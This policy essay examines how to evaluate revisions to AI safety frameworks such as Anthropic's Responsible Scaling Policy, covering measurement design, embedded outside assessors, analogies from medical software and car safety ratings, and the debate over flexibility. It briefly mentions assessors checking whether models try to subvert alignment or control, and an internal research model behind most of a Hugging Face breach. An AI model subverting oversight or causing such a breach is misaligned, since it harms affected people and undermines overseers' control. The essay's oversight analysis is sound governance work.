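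A company should separate changes that don't need to coincide, so that evaluators can tell their effects apart. The delay can lead to more incidents, though. Suppose a company has 40 incidents a month and plans two safeguards, each of which will halve the number. If it introduces them together, incidents fall to 10 a month, and the formula for the months of data needed gives only about 12 days on each side of the change. To measure the second safeguard separately, the company would have to wait about 2.3 months after introducing the first. During the wait it would have 20 incidents a month instead of 10, or about 23 more in total.

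Companies should not delay a change to make its effects easier to measure if the delay could allow serious incidents. They should mainly stagger changes that can wait without harming anyone. For example, a company about to introduce a new filter can postpone a new definition of "incident" by a few months. Changes that affect different outcomes can take effect on the same date. The new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust in version 3.2 and the revised weapons threshold in version 3.3 could have taken effect together without making evaluation much harder, and each version of the policy would have stayed in force longer.

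When the tests themselves change, the company should run the old and new ones together for a period so that scores remain comparable. Automated tests mostly need computing time, but a laboratory trial that takes months may be too expensive to run twice. When a threshold changes, the company should judge the next model or two under both the old rule and the new one. It also needs a dated log of its tests, separate from the policy's changelog, because tests can change while the policy stays the same. In version 2.0 of the RSP, for example, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

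Finally, the company should set a date for reviewing the effect, based on how much data the review needs. A fixed date prevents the company from checking repeatedly and stopping when the numbers look good. Ten checks of accumulating data, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A fixed date also keeps a single bad month from determining when the comparison begins or ends. A mediocre rule may stay in place longer as a result, though the company can still replace a dangerous one early.

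Existing review dates mostly serve purposes other than measuring a policy's effects. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires an outside review about once a year, but Anthropic specifies that it will cover procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes". Such a review can establish whether Risk Reports came out on time, but not whether they led to safer decisions.

### What embedded assessors can add

Even a good public record leaves out much of what happens inside a company. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't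 veto their conclusions, though it can require some redactions.

After Anthropic redacted parts of the November assessment of AI-accelerated research, METR could still publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table where the gaps are, but they can't judge whether they would have reached the same conclusion, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

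OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

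OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

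Restrictions on publishing what employees say could hide the evidence an evaluator most needs about a revision, such as why staff wanted it. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce's agreement rules out publishing results about internal-only models, although its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An internal research model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face breach, so under these terms the public might never see an assessment of such a model.

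The length of these pilots also matters, because assessors who stay for six weeks are unlikely to see how a company behaved both before and after a policy changed. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access. If it then finds more problems, the reason may be the broader access rather than a change in the company's behavior. Repeating some of the original checks with the original level of access would help distinguish between these explanations. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

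### Medical software and car safety ratings

Regulators in other fields have found ways to plan for revision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical software that manufacturers keep retraining. Since the end of 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

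Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided that the program still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed test set. A retrained version that finds only 90% would not be released. The guidance also asks manufacturers to compare the device with and without each change and to consider the combined effect of all the changes. Someone evaluating several changes made at the same time needs much of the same information.

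AI companies could write similar plans for filters and monitors, whose performance they can measure on stored attacks. Writing them for capability thresholds would be harder, because a stroke program has one defined task with known right answers, whereas a safety framework has to cover abilities that no model has yet shown. The FDA can also reject a plan, but no outside body has to approve a change to the RSP.

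Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, revises its tests on a published schedule, now every three years, and manufacturers learn the new requirements in advance. Each rating is labelled with its year, because five stars under an old test may be worth much less under a new one. In 2005 the Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adults. When Euro NCAP tested the ageing model again in 2017, it received zero stars overall, because the tests had become much harder and covered more features. The retest worked roughly like an overlap run, since the same model was scored under both old and new tests, but a score of zero can't give a reliable ratio between the two scales.

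AI companies could easily copy Euro NCAP's practice of dating its results. Saying that a model "did not cross the threshold under version 3.4" is harder to misread later than saying it was below the threshold. But three years between revisions would be far too long for AI, and announcing the exact tests in advance could let developers train models to pass them. AI companies can also revise their own frameworks at any time, whereas carmakers can't change Euro NCAP's tests when one of their cars is about to fail. The dispute over flexibility is largely about whether AI companies should revise their frameworks this freely.

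### The dispute over flexibility

Anthropic argues that it had to replace some commitments because they no longer worked as intended. It found its capability levels much more ambiguous in practice than it had expected, and it thought that some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have defined those safeguards to make compliance easy, but it believed this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

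Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis of version 3.0, mostly accept this reasoning. They see three choices for a company that can't implement adequate safeguards. It could pause and fall behind its competitors. It could keep the promise to pause but use an escape clause, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They also report Anthropic's concern that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. A rule that discourages these declarations also damages the evidence, because the evaluator depends on them.

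Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, now thinks binding promises about the future are harder to get right than he once believed. He worries that staff who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording but neglect its purpose. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits and not assume a change is bad because it loosens something.

Critics respond that a company which can rewrite a rule whenever it becomes inconvenient has not committed to anything. In 2024, the French nonprofit SaferAI criticised version 2.0 of the RSP for replacing precise, measurable commitments with more qualitative ones, which are harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders also can't judge a company by its compliance record if it always changes a rule before breaking it, because the record will be perfect whether the company is careful or reckless.

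GovAI's analysis shares some of these worries. It argues that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It also notes that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. But it points out that the old commitment was never unconditional. The first RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second widened the exception to cases where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

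In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that demanding strong evidence before regulating can delay action on serious risks, and that industries such as tobacco have used such demands to avoid regulation. So a government shouldn't wait for a clean study before requiring safeguards. They also want governments to adopt policies that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document and report what they do. Their argument supports acting early, but it doesn't justify letting companies revise their promises without recording the changes.

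A rule that a company can freely revise binds nobody, as critics say, but outsiders can still test it if the company keeps a record of its changes. Anthropic's Roadmap goals are explicitly non-binding, yet an outsider can often check whether the company met one by its target date. In April 2026, Anthropic replaced its goal of launching "moonshot" security projects with more detailed goals because it had launched the projects. Unlike these goals, a binding promise to take "appropriate" precautions may be impossible to test. Critics and defenders of revisable rules therefore have little reason to disagree about change lists, redlines and archives, because these still let a company revise its rules.

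Critics of Anthropic and people who trust its judgement disagree about whether a company should ever accept a delay to keep a promise it no longer believes in. One possible rule is that a loosened commitment applies only to models whose training begins after the change. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have corrected its footnote about insiders in May 2025, but Claude Opus 4, released eight days later, would have had to meet the old standard. People who trust Anthropic would see this as a pointless delay that could help less careful competitors, while critics would see little value in a promise that the company never has to give anything up to keep.

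Evaluators can collect evidence about how far to trust a company, although they can't settle the question. For each revision, they can record whether it tightened or loosened the rules, how soon a release followed and whether the company would have broken the old text. A company that revises in good faith should sometimes tighten a rule even when this makes an imminent release harder. If its revisions before releases always loosen the rules, the critics' explanation becomes more likely.

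### When a change should not wait

Some changes should go ahead even though they ruin a comparison. If a company finds that its bioweapon filters are off, it should turn them on that day. In less obvious cases, the company has to weigh the harm from waiting against the value of what it would learn.

Suppose a new safeguard would prevent 10 incidents a month, and a clean comparison would delay it by two months, allowing 20 incidents that it would have prevented. Suppose the comparison also has a 20% chance of leading the company to a better design, which would prevent another 3 incidents a month for two years, or 72 in total. On average, the comparison would prevent about 0.2 × 72 = 14 incidents, fewer than the 20 allowed by the delay, so the company should not wait. With a 40% chance of finding the better design, the average rises to about 29, and waiting would be worthwhile. For safeguards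 against catastrophes, even a small chance of disaster during the delay will usually outweigh anything the company could learn.

A company can preserve some evidence even when it has to change a safeguard urgently. It can record the exact time of the switch, save the old system and its logs, and later run the old and new safeguards on stored traffic. It can publish the list of changes a few days late. If engineers can't update every team at once, they can choose the order at random, which allows a fair comparison without slowing the rollout.

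Loosening a rule can be urgent too. During a disease outbreak, a filter might block researchers working on a vaccine, and the company should fix that quickly. A planned product launch is a weaker reason, because the harm from waiting is mostly commercial. To keep companies from calling every convenient change an emergency, a framework could make an urgent loosening expire after, say, 60 days unless the company publishes its evidence and adopts the change through the normal procedure.
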